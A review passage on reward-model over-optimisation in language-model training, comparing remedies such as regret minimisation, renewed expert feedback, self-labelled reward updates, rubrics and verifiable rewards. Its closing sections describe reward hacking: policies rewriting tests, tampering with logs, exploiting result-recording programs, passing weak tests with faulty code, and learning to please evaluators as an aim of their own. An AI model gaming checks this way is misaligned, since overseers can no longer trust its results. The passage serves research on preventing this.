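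The method adds a bonus to answers that score well but that the policy seldom gives, and it allows for larger errors as the policy drifts. The researchers tested it on a policy with 0.5 billion parameters and reported each method's peak gold score, which makes their comparison more informative than most. The cautious version peaked at only 0.79, while PPO reached 1.20, GRPO 1.27 and minimising regret 1.43. Two ensembles peaked at 0.94 and 1.00. A simpler form of the regret method peaked at 1.17, slightly below PPO, so the gain over PPO depends on which form is used.

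The paper also proves that minimising regret does at least as well as the cautious version when the reward model ranks the answers correctly. This is reassuring about mild errors in scale, but the theorem does not cover cases where the highest-scoring answer is bad, which is when over-optimisation does the most harm.

### Renewing the reward model

Unlike these methods, fresh human comparisons give the reward model new information about what people want, and they cover the kinds of answer the policy has begun to give. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies about once a week with crowdworkers' judgements of the latest models. In a test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred a policy trained partly on these fresh comparisons to one trained only on older data. Few tests of remedies use human judges.

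Collecting new judgements every week is expensive, especially from experts, so Ye and Benton tried to learn more from each judgement. Their expert wrote a detailed assessment of a story or plan before scoring it, and they trained the proxy to reproduce the whole assessment. Every few hundred steps, the expert assessed the policy's latest work and the researchers updated the proxy.

Renewing the proxy achieved the full gain of training directly on the expert's scores, with a third as many expert judgements for stories and a tenth as many for research plans. Another version achieved about 80 per cent of the gain for stories with up to 20 times fewer judgements. Early stopping with the original proxy had achieved 8 per cent of the gain for stories and 39 per cent for research plans, so renewal raised the peak considerably as well as postponing the decline.

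The written reasons seem to have been essential. When the proxy learned only to predict the expert's numerical scores, over-optimisation returned within 200 steps of every update, even with as many examples as in the most expensive version. The researchers ran each method only once or twice, and a language model's assessments may be more consistent and easier to imitate than a person's.

Some methods update the reward model without new human judgements. Huang and colleagues give the reward model the policy's internal activity as input, along with its answer. After each training step, they retrain a small part of the reward model on the policy's newest answers, treating the highest-scoring answer in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The method raised the win rate on Reddit summaries from 75.3 to 81.6 per cent. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model judges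 the answers, it raised the length-corrected win rate of an 8-billion-parameter policy from 28.4 to 34.5 per cent.

The reward model supplied its own labels here, which could reinforce its mistakes. One of the paper's controls suggests this risk is real. When the researchers retrained the reward model in the same way but without the policy's internal activity, the win rate on summaries fell to 66.9 per cent, well below the result with no retraining. On AlpacaEval 2, however, the same control gave a small improvement.

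*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the reward model's own scores. The reward model learns to predict the average score for each prompt. The method treats answers that score well above this average as good examples and those well below it as bad ones, and mostly leaves out the rest early in training. Average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0 to 77.3 per cent. A policy trained with the improved reward model scored 54.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, up from 51.7.

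Such methods can make a reward model's existing judgements more consistent on new kinds of answer, but they cannot detect wrong judgements. If a policy learns that apologies earn high scores, its apologetic answers will score above average and be treated as good examples. The gains reported so far have also been measured by language models and benchmarks, not by people.

### Higher peaks on small models

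Early stopping, KL penalties and constraints mainly help developers stay near a peak that the reward model determines. Renewed expert feedback has the best evidence for raising that peak, followed by the regret and sign methods. The evidence on ensembles is mixed. They improved summaries at the same amount of drift in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, but reached lower peaks than PPO in the regret study.

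Most of the policies in these tests had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only commercial product among them. The reward models were often small too, and small reward models have the most errors to correct. The shrinking gains that Ono and colleagues found suggest that some remedies may add little to a large reward model with plenty of data.

A model or an automatic measure gave the final scores in all of these tests except the weekly updates at Anthropic. If it favours the same features as the reward model, the remedies look better than they are. Ono and colleagues also used gold scores to choose each method's settings, and the regret study used its gold model to estimate how large the errors might be. A company would have to replace that gold model with people, and paying them would reduce the savings expected from these methods.

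### Written criteria and automatic checks

Developers can also replace the learned reward with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to grade answers. They then don't have to infer quality from labellers' quick choices. An expert can read the rubric, see why an answer got its score and correct a bad criterion, which is much harder to do with a reward model's weights.

Errors can then occur in whatever the rubric omits and in how the grader interprets it. In the earlier lease example, an answer could earn all six points for the early-termination clause while giving false advice about the deposit, because no criterion mentions deposits. Wang and colleagues add in their survey that a model used as a judge passes on its own blind spots and wording preferences, which a policy can learn to exploit.

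Ye and Benton also tested rubrics that a strong model wrote after seeing the expert's assessments. For stories, rubrics achieved up to 35 per cent of the possible gain with about 3,000 expert judgements, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training. Nearly all the improvement came from the first rubric. After the policy optimised against it, revised rubrics gave almost every story a high score and no longer helped separate good from bad. For research plans, rubrics did no better than a simple grading prompt. The graders were no stronger than the policies, so a more capable grader might get further with the same criteria.

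RLVR, which now probably uses most of the computing in language models' reinforcement learning, removes more of the original problem. When a check compares the final answer with the known solution, the answer's length, flattery or confidence does not affect the reward. If the solution is right, a wrong answer cannot earn the reward by being persuasive.

But the check covers only the final answer. Suppose a policy makes 16 attempts at a multiple-choice question with four options and guesses every time. About four will be correct by luck, and GRPO will give each an advantage of about 1.73. Training then reinforces everything in those attempts, including any invented reasoning. Wang and colleagues call this a gap between process and outcome, because a sound argument and a fabricated one earn the same score when both end in the right answer.

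A policy with software tools may be able to interfere with the check itself. Wang and colleagues give the examples of rewriting the tests, tampering with logs and exploiting the programs that record results. A developer can often close such a loophole once it is known, as Cursor did by counting broken tool calls as failures, but each repair covers only the exploit that somebody has noticed. A learned reward's bias towards confident answers is much harder to remove than such a loophole, because confidence is often appropriate. Weak tests can also leave the original problem in place. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a policy rewarded for writing programs that passed two simple tests produced faulty code that more evaluators accepted.

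Exploits may also carry over from one check to another. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites evidence that a model trained on apparently harmless shortcuts can learn to pursue satisfying the evaluator as an aim separate from doing the task. If this happens widely, fixing individual loopholes will not be enough, because the model will also optimise for whatever earns reward in the next check.
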